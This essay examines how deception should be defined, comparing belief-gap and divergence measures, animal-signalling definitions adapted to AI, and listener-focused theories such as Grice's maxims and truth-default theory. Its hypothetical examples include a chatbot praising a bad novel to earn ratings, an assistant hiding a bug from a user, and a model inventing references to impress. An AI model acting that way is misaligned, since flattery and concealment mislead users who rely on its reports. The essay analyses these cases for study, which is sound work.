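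For a more general measure, Tarsney suggests something like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. Imagine that a forecaster pays a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. Someone who gave it 100% pays nothing, and the penalty rises steeply as p approaches zero. If the endorsed probabilities are correct, the divergence is the extra penalty that the buyer can expect to pay for using his own probabilities instead. With an endorsed probability of q and an actual one of b, it is

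D = q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)).

Before the advert, this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.02. Afterwards, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.32. The plain gap grew two and a half times, but the divergence grew about fifteen times, because the buyer now gives only a 5% chance to something that he would, if informed, give a 30% chance. (The divergence isn't symmetrical. Swapping the two beliefs gives about 0.02 and 0.20.)

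The two measures agree here, but not always. Suppose a listener would endorse a probability of 0.90, and a statement moves her from 0.81 to 0.98. The plain gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.08, which counts as helping her, but the divergence rises from about 0.03 to 0.08, which counts as misleading her. Someone who cares most about false certainty has a reason to prefer the divergence, but the definition alone doesn't determine which measure to use.

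### Statements that mislead by accident

True evidence can lead people to a false conclusion. For much of the twentieth century, doctors told patients that stress caused stomach ulcers, before researchers found that a bacterium was usually responsible. This advice misled patients by an objective standard but not by Tarsney's, because a patient who had read all the research then available would have believed the same thing. This seems to be an advantage of Tarsney's definition.

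Early election results are a harder case. A friend truthfully tells you that Smith is well ahead with a tenth of the votes counted, and you raise your estimate of Smith's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. But the early votes come from Smith's home region, and if you had seen the published regional figures, you would have said 20%. If other listeners tend to react as you did, the friend's statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although it was true and the friend told you everything they knew. Similarly, the first argument in a balanced lecture may move students the wrong way until they hear the second. Tarsney can deal with the lecture, since a "statement" can be of any length and we can judge the whole lecture together. For the election result, the best reply is that "deceptive" here describes the sentence and not the friend. The listener needs the regional figures whatever the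 friend intended, and Tarsney's main remedy is to attach missing context to AI statements.

The same reply applies to honest mistakes. Thormann objects to Tarsney's definition with a case in which Mary mistakenly shows John the wrong date on her phone. If we read "deceptive" as "misleading", this is no counterexample, since Mary did mislead John. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, concede that "misleading output" or "incidental falsehoods" may be a better label for false beliefs that a model causes without strategy. They still use "deception" broadly, partly because experimenters often can't tell whether a model's behaviour was strategic.

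Thormann also objects that knowing how a system produced one false belief helps us predict how many more it will produce, because a system that tracks its listeners' beliefs can adapt a deception to each of them, while one that merely makes mistakes cannot. Tarsney allows that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of situations. This gives investigators a good reason to look for aims, but it does not follow that a statement must have an aim behind it to be misleading.

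### Private facts and stubborn listeners

The definition works less well for the seller's sentence about the garage. Only the seller knows that the gearbox is failing, so on a strict reading that fact is not "available" information. Even with the whole public internet, the novice could only estimate how often gearboxes fail in cars of that age. The seller's sentence moves him away from that estimate, so it counts as deceptive. But an honest seller who said the same thing about a sound car would move him just as far, so his sentence would count as deceptive too. If we count the seller's statement as available information, the novice might endorse believing it in both cases, and then neither seller would be deceptive.

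Tarsney is mainly concerned with language models, whose information comes largely from public text, so the problem may rarely arise for them. It does arise for the dealer's chatbot, which answers from private service records. The natural fix is to count whatever the speaker knows as available information. The definition still wouldn't refer to the speaker's aim, but it would no longer depend on the listener alone.

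Some listeners would not change their minds whatever they read. Suppose a man is 80% sure that NASA faked the moon landings and, after reading everything and thinking for a month, would be 90% sure. Judged against that 90%, a forged memo that moves him there is not deceptive about the landings, but a genuine photograph that shakes his confidence is. However, he would also see the photograph during that month, so it could count as deceptive only if other material, or his own stubbornness, would later cancel its effect. The memo is still deceptive about whether it is genuine, unless he would also refuse to accept that it was forged.

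Tarsney's definition could avoid such cases by requiring that listeners reason well under semi-ideal conditions. But somebody would then have to decide what counts as reasoning well, and the definition is partly meant to avoid giving developers and regulators that power.

The therapy doll shows a drawback of Tarsney's standard. A doll makes no statement, but suppose we extend the definition to cover it. We could show a woman with severe dementia the manufacturer's label, explain how the doll was made and give her all afternoon to think about it, and she might still believe that it was a baby. In that case the doll has not moved her away from anything she would endorse, so Sharkey and Sharkey's clearest human example of deception without intention is not deception by Tarsney's standard, although both approaches look only at the effect on the listener. We could ask instead what she would have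 endorsed before her illness, which seems closer to what most relatives would care about, but we can't put her earlier self in semi-ideal conditions to find out.

### Which listeners?

Tarsney's definition requires only that a statement *tends* to mislead. A statement can therefore be deceptive even if a particular listener sees through it, as the mechanic did with the seller. The verb "deceive", by contrast, applies only when someone is actually misled, and Sætra likewise uses "deception" only for attempts that work. But a statement may tend to mislead some groups of listeners and not others, so whether it counts as deceptive under Tarsney's definition can depend on which group we consider.

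Suppose Ann thinks an operation has a 30% chance of relieving her back pain, and Ben thinks it has a 70% chance of relieving his. If fully informed, both would say 60%. A hospital leaflet full of success stories raises each estimate by 20 points.

| | Before | After | Would endorse | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

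The leaflet informs Ann and misleads Ben. If half the readers are like Ann and half like Ben, the average gap stays at 0.20. It falls if more of them are like Ann and rises if fewer are. If the gap is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, the leaflet misleads on average unless at least 63% of readers are like Ann.

Tarsney can reply that the definition refers to the person a statement is addressed to, so the leaflet can be deceptive for Ben and not for Ann without contradiction. That works for a single conversation. But to rate an AI system as a whole, Tarsney proposes comparing people's beliefs before and after they see its output with the beliefs they endorse when informed, across many people and many questions. The result is likely to depend on which people are chosen. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment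 in which deceptive feedback from an AI system had a larger effect on participants who trusted AI more. A test on sceptical computer scientists could therefore make a system look safer than it would be for the people most likely to rely on it.

Averaging over listeners can also obscure the fact that some were deceived. As Tarsney notes, most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. Suppose 100 people receive an email falsely claiming that their bank account is frozen, and each would otherwise have put the chance of this at 5%. Ninety-nine recognise a scam, check their accounts and drop to 3%, while one goes to 95%. If the endorsed belief is 0%, the average gap falls from 0.05 to about 0.04. Counting how many people ended up better informed gives the same result, since 99 of them did. The divergence rises from about 0.05 to 0.06, because it gives so much weight to the victim's near-certainty,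 but with one victim in a thousand it would fall too.

A sensible definition should still count the scammer's email as deceptive even if the other 99 people were careful. The best reply is to define "misleading" relative to a group of listeners, as we define "poisonous" relative to a species. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, whatever it does to the average mammal, and the email is misleading to trusting account holders. We would then report the effect on each group separately, so that gains in one don't cancel losses in another. But almost any sentence will mislead somebody, so we still have to decide which groups count and how large an effect is too large, and we can't decide that from data about listeners' beliefs.

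One option is to count the people the speaker was trying to reach. This gives the right answer for the scammer, who is looking for the one trusting recipient, but it brings the speaker's aim back into the definition. Another is to count whoever receives the message, which keeps aims out. But a seller who realises that the sentence about the garage doesn't work on mechanics could turn them away and show the car only to novices. The same sentence would then count as more deceptive because the seller chose who heard it.

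## Does a definition need both the speaker and the listener?

Biologists who study animal signals can't ask a bird what it meant by an alarm call. If they looked only at the effect on the birds that heard it, they couldn't tell a trick from a mistake. Some therefore define deception by conditions on both the sender and the receiver of a signal, and several AI researchers have borrowed the idea.

### False alarms

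Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, start from a 1986 definition by Mitchell. For Mitchell, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. For example, a bird deceives its neighbours if it gives the call (Y) that its species usually gives when a predator is near (X), and they flee although there is no predator. Researchers infer that the call means "predator" because birds usually give it when one is near, and because listeners react as they would to a real one. "Means" here doesn't refer to anything in the caller's mind.

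As Mitchell pointed out, a bird that mistakes a falling branch for a hawk would also be a deceiver under this definition. Searcy and Nowicki try to solve this by adding a benefit to the signaller, which in biology means passing on more genes to later generations. On their definition, deception occurs when:

- a receiver registers something Y from a signaller;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
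- X is not the case.

A bird that gives a false alarm and eats the food its neighbours leave behind meets all three conditions. If it is instead frightened by a branch and flees with the others, it gains nothing and has only made an error. Biologists call the first case *functional* deception, because the behaviour has the effects of deception whether or not the animal has intentions or beliefs.

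The benefit condition works better for habits than for single signals. If the bird that took fright at the branch was slow to take off and ended up with the food, its mistake benefited it, so the definition, read literally, makes it a deceiver. The same goes for Mary, whose mistake about the date saved her from John's mockery. Conversely, if the novice had paid for the car with a forged cheque, the seller would have gained nothing and so would not have deceived the novice, which is hard to accept. A lucky mistake or an unprofitable trick matters little to a biologist, because natural selection averages over many calls, but it matters much more when the question is whether one person deceived another on a single occasion.

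### Rewards instead of genes

Kenton and colleagues adapted this definition to AI in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). An AI system has no offspring, so they suggest that a response benefits the system if it leads to a higher reward in training or serves whatever goal the system seems to pursue in unfamiliar situations. Developers choose the reward, which makes benefit easier to measure in AI than in animals. They may also be able to prevent deception by changing what they reward, although they may never eliminate all errors, which have many causes, including chance.

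Kenton and colleagues disagree with Searcy and Nowicki about when silence is deceptive. Suppose a bird calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds. Searcy and Nowicki don't think its silence is deceptive, because the bird has kept to its convention. They also point out that animals competing for mates or territory have no reason to expect cooperation. But people want cooperation from an AI assistant, so Kenton and colleagues think withholding a signal can be deceptive. An assistant might notice a serious bug in a user's code and not mention it, because users give better ratings after good news. If the user takes the silence to mean that the code works, the assistant has deceived them.

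Another disagreement is about whether deception has to harm the listener. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who calls misinformation deception when it is sent systematically, benefits the sender, and harms the listener. Kenton and colleagues don't require harm. They want to count white lies as deception because they want to know whether an AI's statements are true even when a false one would benefit the user.

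*AI Deception*, the 2025 survey mentioned earlier, has a longer definition, in which a signaller sends a signal at a particular time, and the receiver forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if:

- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit;
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief;
- the receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's belief.

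The word "potential" accounts for the forged cheque. To exclude lucky errors, the survey looks for a pattern. The signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, recur in similar situations, and make a measurable difference to what receivers believe and do. An invented reference that happens to impress one user is therefore only a hallucination, but a model that regularly invents references because they impress users is deceiving them. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, by contrast, puts hallucinations and strategic deception in a single taxonomy because both give people false beliefs.

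The survey's condition about conflicting beliefs is strange because it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, but not to be false. When Pablo Ibbieta's lie about his comrade turned out to be true, the guards put off his execution. All three conditions hold, so the survey's definition counts this as deception, although the guards' belief was true. Elsewhere the survey describes deception as causing *false* beliefs, so it seems to use two different standards for the receiver's belief. The condition also fits badly with the survey's aim of defining deception without relying on mental states. It avoids intention, but applying it requires knowing what the system believes, or at least what plays the role of a belief.

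### A butterfly and a flatterer

The viceroy butterfly shows how the definitions work without a humanlike mind. In the traditional account, which *When Less is More* (2025) still uses, the viceroy is a harmless mimic of the poisonous monarch. *Changing your taste*, a researcher's account of work on viceroys, explains that monarchs and their relatives, queens, take in heart poisons from the plants they eat as caterpillars that make many predators vomit. A bird that leaves a viceroy alone benefits the butterfly, and avoiding it would be appropriate if its wings meant a foul taste. In the traditional account the viceroy's wings don't mean that, so all of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions hold.

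Viceroys sometimes taste bad, though. *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, a 1991 letter in *Nature*, challenged the traditional account that viceroys are Batesian mimics, meaning an edible species that looks like an inedible one. Later research found that how bad viceroys taste is related to how common queen butterflies are, according to the University of Arizona's *A Tasty Florida Butterfly Turns Sour*. Prudic (2011), in *A mimic without its model*, describes a continuum from mimics that deceive predators to pairs of bad-tasting species that share a warning pattern, and so share the losses while predators learn to avoid it.

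By Searcy and Nowicki's definition, a foul-tasting viceroy doesn't deceive the bird that avoids it, even if its wings, the bird's reaction and the benefit to the viceroy are exactly the same as for a tasty one. The difference is the butterfly's taste, which is what the signal is about. A definition therefore needs a signal, a response and a way to tell whether the response fits the facts.

The survey's definition fits the viceroy poorly for another reason. A butterfly presumably has no belief about how it tastes, so the bird's belief cannot conflict with the butterfly's. This is awkward for a definition that the survey bases on animal signalling.

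Flattery by a chatbot is a harder test. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her first novel, which is bad, and asks whether it's ready for publishers. The chatbot tells her it's superb, so she gives the answer a top rating and sends the novel to literary agents. If ratings feed into training, her response benefits the system. Her response would have been appropriate if the praise had meant that the novel was good. Because it isn't good, the chatbot deceived her under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

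If she had doubted the praise but enjoyed it, and had given the top rating out of pleasure, she would not have been responding to the supposed quality of the novel. Kenton and colleagues would probably call this manipulation rather than deception. Their definition of manipulation includes responses that benefit the system because something bypassed the person's rational deliberation, and one of their examples is charming someone with compliments.

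Or suppose the developer stops using ratings in training. The woman's response no longer brings the system any reward, so the same false praise might count as an error. But the developer still benefits if she keeps paying for her subscription. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* covers such cases by allowing a robot's deceptive signal to serve either its own ends or a third party's. Danaher calls the issue of whose motives the signals serve the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man. Kenton and colleagues' definition seems to need a similar addition. Otherwise a company could turn deception into error by changing its training method, even if its chatbot told users the same falsehoods and the company made the same money from them.

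*AI Deception* lists flattery of this kind as deception, but its formal conditions support this only if the chatbot believes that the novel is bad. If the chatbot praises every manuscript and has no view of this one, it has no belief that could conflict with the woman's. The survey's test for patterns gives a more sensible answer, since the chatbot repeats the praise because it benefits from it. The survey also describes *sustained* deception, in which a series of signals keeps someone's beliefs away from the truth in ways that benefit the signaller. This would apply if the chatbot praised each chapter for a year and the woman eventually left her job to write, even if no single compliment had much effect.

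The table compares the two AI definitions and also applies them to people and animals. For the survey's definition, it uses the three formal conditions rather than the test for patterns. The comparison assumes that ratings feed into training.

| Is it deception? | Kenton and colleagues | *AI Deception* |
|---|---|---|
| Mary shows John the wrong date, believing it herself | Yes | No |
| Ibbieta accidentally sends the guards to the right place | No | Yes |
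| A tasty viceroy puts off a bird | Yes | Unclear |
| A chatbot praises a bad novel that it represents as bad | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot praises a good novel that it represents as bad | No | Yes |
| A chatbot with no view of a bad novel praises it | Yes | Unclear |

Both definitions include the speaker and the listener, but they agree on only one of these cases. They differ mainly because Kenton and colleagues compare the listener's response with the facts, while the survey compares the listener's belief with the speaker's. So even if deception involves both the speaker and the listener, knowing this leaves most of its definition unsettled.

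### The argument that deception belongs to the pair

These definitions build in both sides without arguing that they have to. The argument for the definition claim goes roughly as follows:

1. Deceiving requires a deceived person.
2. The same message can deceive one listener and not another.
3. What a message conveys depends on what the speaker and listener take for granted.
4. So deception belongs to the speaker and listener together, and not to either of them alone.

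The claim that deceiving requires a deceived person is true of the verb, but it is less clear that it holds for deception as an activity. Some psychologists use the noun more broadly. Masip and colleagues (2004) define deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not", and *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which tests language models for deception, starts from their definition. We might also say that a con artist is practising deception even when someone sees through him.

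The deceived person also doesn't have to be the person the speaker is talking to. The seller could praise the car in a fake phone call, knowing the novice was listening. If deception belongs to a pair, the pair is the person who sent the message and the person who ended up with the false belief.

The same message can deceive some listeners and not others, as the mechanic and the novice show. In a game from *When Less is More*, a sender sees the result of a coin toss and tells a receiver either the truth or a lie. The sender gains only if the receiver guesses wrong, so the sender should lie to a receiver who is trusting and tell the truth to one who expects lies. If the coin lands heads and the sender says "heads", the report informs the trusting receiver and misleads the suspicious one. Someone who knew only how the coin landed and what the sender said couldn't tell whether the report would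 mislead.

Silence gives the clearest example of the premise about what people take for granted. If a woman has promised to ring her husband whenever she is going to be late, he can infer that she is on time when she doesn't ring. Without the promise, he can't infer much. She could therefore deceive him by not ringing, but only because of an understanding between them.

Most of what people take for granted isn't private, however. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, points out that words have no built-in meanings, and that a child learns what "dog" means from people who say it while pointing at dogs. The seller and the novice didn't decide between them what "garage" means. For this reason, *Truth and Deception* (2026), which models a sender reporting to a receiver, penalizes the sender separately for departing from the shared language and for distorting the receiver's beliefs. We can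 check whether a report departs from the language without knowing anything about the particular listener, but we need to know about the listener to check whether it distorts their beliefs.

Deception also depends on how other people have used a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a deceiver has to exploit expectations about how a signal is normally used, and that repeated exploitation can erode those expectations. If every seller of a neglected car said that it had never needed a garage, buyers would learn to ask what that meant, and the sentence would no longer mislead them. The seller can mislead the novice partly because many other people have used similar sentences honestly.

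The premises therefore support a different conclusion from the argument's. An *episode* of deceiving someone requires a speaker, a listener and something the listener gets wrong, and usually a community whose habits give the message its meaning, so "the pair" is too small a unit. It also doesn't follow that everything we call deceptive is an episode of this kind.

### Attempts that fail

One objection to a two-sided definition is that it excludes failed attempts, which can be just as wrong as successful ones. The seller behaved the same way towards the mechanic and the novice, and failed to deceive the mechanic only because the mechanic had a good ear. Whether the seller is honest does not seem to depend on how gullible the buyer is.

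Defenders of the definition claim can accept all of this. Attempted murder is a serious crime, but we still need a word for killing, and defining murder as a kind of killing doesn't excuse people who try and fail. Similarly, the seller may have wronged the mechanic without deceiving her. For Thormann, strategic deception requires success, but a system that meets the conditions on its own internal states without producing a false belief has *attempted* it.

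This reply doesn't work for every two-sided definition. Kenton and colleagues require the listener to respond in a way that benefits the speaker, and the mechanic didn't. Their definition leaves out what the speaker was trying to do, so they can't use it to distinguish the seller's failed attempt from an innocent remark that nobody cared about. They could add that some signals *usually* benefit the speaker by misleading people, even if they sometimes fail. But then they would be describing what a signal tends to do, not an interaction that has taken place.

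### Fragile glasses and keys

This suggests a more serious objection to the definition claim, which is that we might explain "deceptive" by mentioning listeners and still hold that deceptiveness belongs to the message. Fragility is a disposition of this kind. A glass is fragile if it would break easily when struck, so we can't explain "fragile" without mentioning something that strikes the glass. But the fragility belongs to the glass alone, and the glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Tarsney's definition of deception takes the same form, since it depends on what a statement *tends* to do to the listener's beliefs.

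The objection shows that the argument doesn't establish the definition claim. A glass might survive a fall onto carpet but not onto stone, and it doesn't follow that fragility belongs to the glass and the floor as a pair. Likewise, a sentence that fools the novice but not the mechanic doesn't show that deceptiveness belongs to the seller and the novice as a pair.

Unlike fragility, a message's power to mislead can change while the message stays the same. A glass is fragile because of its own material, so it stays fragile wherever we put it. A message is more like a key, which can no longer open a certain door if someone changes the lock. If the seller had the gearbox replaced at home by a skilled friend, "It has never needed a garage" would no longer mislead buyers about whether the car was sound. The same phrase would also stop misleading buyers if they learned to treat it as a warning sign.

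The power to open the door belongs to the key, even though it depends on the lock. Likewise, a tendency to mislead belongs to the message, even though it depends on the listeners and the facts. This seems to be the best answer to the objection. The adjective "deceptive" can apply to a message that nobody has received, as long as we can say which listeners it would mislead and about what. The definition claim is therefore right about the verb "deceive", which needs an actual victim, but wrong about the adjective. People who argue about whether deception is "in" the message or "in" the interaction may just have different words in mind.

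### Illusions that people help to make

Some writers go further than the definition claim. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares robots and talking machines to stage magic. We usually think of the magician as creating an illusion and the audience as watching it, but there is no act without spectators who follow the story and give it meaning. If machines deceive people at all, Coeckelbergh argues, the illusion is "co-created and co-performed" by designers, users and the machines themselves. Any problem then concerns the relation between the human and the machine, and not the machine's properties. (Coeckelbergh also concludes that users share the responsibility, which is a separate claim.)

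Coeckelbergh wants not only to explain where illusions come from but also to give up the contrast between reality and illusion that the word "deception" usually relies on. For someone playing Pokémon Go, a phone game about catching imaginary creatures in real streets, chasing a creature and crossing the road are parts of a single experience. Similarly, if a robot performs an emotion successfully, the emotion is simply there in the user's experience. The performance fails if other people, or the user later, say that the emotion isn't real. Coeckelbergh would have us ask whether the performance and its consequences are good for the people involved, for instance whether it is good for frail elderly people to take part in a "performance of care" with a robot.

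These questions are useful, and we can ask them without first settling what an emotion is. But a belief can be false only if something makes it false. The seller and the novice could jointly perform the sale of a sound car and both go home happy, even though the gearbox was failing. If we can't appeal to the state of the gearbox, we can't say that the novice's belief was false before the car broke down, only that the performance had gone well until then.

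Coeckelbergh could reply that the argument concerns companionship and play, not gearboxes, and that it aims to replace talk of deception, not to define it. That is fair, but then Coeckelbergh's thesis gives little support to the definition claim. The problem also arises for robots. Coeckelbergh grants that a failed performance is a problem if somebody claimed the machine has emotions, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that claim unless it might be untrue. Treating this as a conflict between two performances doesn't help, because we would still need a reason to side with one of them.

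Claims about a robot can be true or false even if we don't appeal to hidden inner feelings. Danaher discusses a similar view by Damiano and Dumouchel, for whom a robot's emotional signals are "true" or "false" according to how well they help humans and robots to coordinate. Danaher agrees that we should judge a robot by its behaviour rather than by any feeling behind it, but thinks that claims about what a robot can do can still be more or less accurate. For example, painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but we could check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe their clothes. On this approach, a robot's affection is deceptive only if it is inconsistent with the rest of its behaviour, so Paro's users may be less deceived than Sharkey and Sharkey think. Many people will find this standard too lenient for Paro, but it does allow that users can be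 wrong about a robot.

Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, also gives the audience an active part but explicitly doesn't deny that there is an external reality. Natale argues that researchers usually treat deception as a breakdown in communication, although much of it is part of how media normally work. Cinema shows still pictures fast enough for us to see movement. Voice assistants such as Alexa have humanlike voices that help people fit them into their homes, and users imagine a personality for them. Natale calls this "banal deception". It can benefit users, who often know roughly what is going on, but it can also do harm. A voice that makes an assistant feel familiar may reinforce the idea that assistants should be women, and people who enjoy a platform may not notice how much data it collects.

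If all of this is deception, it is a problem for the premise that deceiving requires a deceived person. A film-goer sees movement where there are only still pictures, but she doesn't believe that the actors are moving about behind the screen. Natale would reply that the line between belief and disbelief is blurred. For example, people who follow influencers online know that the accounts are staged, yet still feel that they are seeing the real person. This may well be true of some followers, but the cinema example seems better described as an illusion, since learning how projectors work would teach the film-goer nothing about the story or the actors.

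The missing information matters more in an example that Danaher takes from Kaminsky and colleagues. A household robot turns its eyes away from its owner while a hidden camera keeps filming her. The owner helps to create the impression of privacy, because she reads the robot's eyes as she would a person's. She may also be content with the relationship. But if she later finds the camera, she will learn that she was wrong to think nothing was watching her.

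## How much does the listener contribute to being deceived?

The owner of the household robot helped to cause her own false belief. According to the causal claim, speaker and listener usually both contribute to such a belief. To study the listener's part, some researchers have asked how people draw false conclusions from what they hear, and others have measured which listeners believe which lies.

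### What listeners add to a message

In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, a driver tells a passer-by that the car is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. This answer could be true even if the garage had closed years ago, but the driver concludes that it is probably open and sells petrol, because the answer would otherwise be useless. Grice thought that people make such inferences constantly. They assume that the other person is cooperating, meaning contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires, and they fill any gaps to fit this assumption.

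Grice divided this cooperative principle into four kinds of maxims, set out in *Grice's Cooperation Principle and Conversational Maxims*: quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), quantity (say as much as the exchange requires and no more), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear).

The novice reasoned the same way the driver did. He had asked about the car's history and assumed that the seller was being cooperative and would have mentioned a failing gearbox, so he took the reply to mean that nothing was wrong. That conclusion depended on his assumption as well as on what the seller said.

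The same assumption can lead a listener to the truth if the speaker breaks a maxim openly. Suppose the novice had asked about the gearbox, and the seller had winced and said, "The radio is excellent." The novice would have noticed that the answer was irrelevant, assumed the seller had a reason for giving it, and concluded that the gearbox was bad.

In Steven McCornack's information manipulation theory (1992), a deceptive speaker breaks a maxim *covertly*, and the listener still assumes the speaker is following it. McCornack sorts deceptive messages by which of four kinds of maxim they break, and the seller could have broken a maxim of any kind.

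| Kind of maxim | What the listener assumes | How the seller could covertly break it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The speaker believes what they are saying | "I had the gearbox rebuilt last year" |
| Quantity | The speaker hasn't left out anything important | "It has never needed a garage" |
| Relation | The answer bears on the question | When the buyer asks about the gearbox: "My daughter learned to drive in it" |
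| Manner | The speaker is being as clear as they can | When the buyer asks about the gearbox: "It changes gear like any car of its age" |

In every row, the false belief depends on both the words and the assumption, but the listener contributes more in the last three. The novice only has to believe the seller to fall for the story about the rebuild, whereas he has to work out for himself why the remark about the daughter might be reassuring.

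The categories overlap. "It has never needed a garage" leaves out the gearbox, but its use of "needed" is also unclear, so it could go in the last row too. Critics have also complained that the theory doesn't explain how speakers turn what they know into a deceptive message, and that it makes no predictions an experiment could refute. The theory is more useful for describing what listeners take for granted than for explaining when deception succeeds.

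### Does conversation help the deceiver?

David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory predicts that speaker and listener adjust to each other throughout a conversation. Deceivers have to invent a plausible story while hiding any signs of nerves, and their first attempts are often awkward. But suspicious listeners tend to show their suspicion, so a deceiver who watches them can see what to repair. Listeners can also fill gaps in the story with plausible explanations, becoming what *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) calls "unwitting accomplices". For example, if a novice car buyer says, "I suppose you mostly drove it on motorways," the seller only needs to nod.

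The theory therefore predicts that deceivers will do better in a two-way conversation than in a speech. This isn't obvious, since someone giving a speech doesn't have to face awkward questions.

Burgoon, Buller and Floyd tested the prediction on pairs of American students, half of them friends and half strangers. One member of each pair, the speaker, talked about topics printed on cards, such as a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had ever had to do. The colour of a number on each card indicated whether the speaker should be truthful or deceptive. Speakers could deceive by lying, leaving things out, being vague or in any other way. Each speaker gave two truthful and two deceptive answers, and half of the speakers began with the deceptive ones. In the dialogue condition, the pair discussed each topic as in a normal conversation. In the monologue condition, the speaker went through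 all the cards while the listener kept quiet. The listeners didn't know the speakers had instructions to deceive them.

The paper reports 64 participants, but this seems to mean 64 pairs, or 128 people. It lists 32 speakers in each condition, which makes 64 without the listeners, and the statistical tests also fit 64 speakers.

Each listener then watched a recording of one truthful and one deceptive answer and rated both answers on a seven-point scale for qualities such as completeness, clarity, directness and fluency. The average ratings were as follows.

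| | Truthful answers | Deceptive answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 5.27 | 5.26 | 0.01 |
| Monologue | 5.03 | 4.57 | 0.46 |

Deceptive answers sounded worse than truthful ones in monologue but not in dialogue. This pattern was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in twenty).

These ratings measure how good an answer sounded, not whether the listener believed it. The experimenters measured detection by asking both speaker and listener to rate each answer's truthfulness from 0 to 10, and counted the gap between the two ratings as the listener's error. Burgoon and colleagues conclude that listeners detected deception less accurately in dialogue. But the two results most relevant to this conclusion had p values of 0.077 and 0.093, so neither was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

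Speakers may also have deceived more mildly in dialogue. By their own ratings, their truthful and deceptive answers were 6.05 points apart in dialogue and 7.65 in monologue, although this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Burgoon and colleagues point out that this possible difference makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. It might also help explain why deceptive answers sounded so good in dialogue.

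The theory proposes that conversation creates rapport, which makes listeners less critical, but support for this mechanism was mixed. Friends reported more rapport, similarity and trust after dialogue than after monologue (5.14 against 4.68 out of 7), but among strangers the difference had disappeared by the second answer they rated. Friends also reported more rapport than strangers overall, yet they were no better or worse at detecting deception.

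Listeners judged truthful answers more accurately than deceptive ones, with average errors of about 2 points and 5 points across both conditions. This was the clearest result about detection, and it had little to do with conversation. Speakers rated their own deceptive answers only 2.35 for truthfulness on average, so errors of about 5 points suggest that listeners took many of those answers to be mostly true.

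Other experiments compare people who take part in a conversation with people who only watch it. In *Interpersonal deception* (1991), fifty observers each watched recordings of two interviews. The interviewers believed the interviewees more than the observers did and were worse at spotting deception. Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, likewise found that listeners who took part were more lenient and less accurate than observers. The same three researchers had earlier made a similar comparison using the dialogue and monologue experiment, so the results may not be independent of it. If these findings are right, the novice might have judged better by listening while a friend did the talking.

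### Believing by default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Timothy Levine gives conversation a much smaller role. He argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't even consider the possibility of deception. One possible trigger is a conflict between what the speaker says and what the listener already knows. The mechanic had such a trigger because she knew what a whining gearbox meant, whereas the novice could have heard the same noise on a test drive and thought nothing of it.

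Levine used to see this readiness to believe as lazy thinking but now considers it useful. Communication would hardly work without it, and because most people are honest most of the time, it usually leads to true beliefs. It is also hard to get rid of. In an early experiment by McCornack and Levine, listeners leaned towards belief even when the experimenters had made them highly suspicious.

A simple calculation shows why the habit of believing others usually helps. Suppose a listener believes 70% of true statements and 70% of lies. She will correctly judge 70% of the truths and 30% of the lies. If half of the statements are lies, she will be right half of the time. If only a tenth are lies, she will be right 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the time, but if nine-tenths are lies, this falls to 34%. A model by Hee Sun Park and Levine generalises this calculation and predicts that accuracy rises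 in a straight line with the proportion of honest statements.

*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the predicted pattern in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. The pattern held whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they knew the speaker. Levine and colleagues regard the model as incompatible with interpersonal deception theory.

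In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, Burgoon (2015) replied that the model describes a pattern without explaining it, and that Levine's group had mischaracterised interpersonal deception theory and misunderstood what makes deception interactive. Burgoon also argued that the theory could explain the same results, and that listeners' judgments do vary with how deceptive the messages are. Park and Levine (2015) answered in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* that listeners are generally insensitive to whether a speaker is honest, both in conversation and elsewhere, and used Burgoon's own data to support this claim.

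Burgoon's complaint about explanation fairly applies to the model, which would work for anyone who believed most statements, whatever their reason. It is less fair to truth-default theory as a whole, which does offer a reason. But Levine and colleagues' experiments don't rule out an effect of conversation. If a listener believed 80% of what she heard in conversation and 70% of what she heard on a recording, her accuracy would rise with the proportion of honest statements in both settings, yet she would still fall for more lies in conversation.

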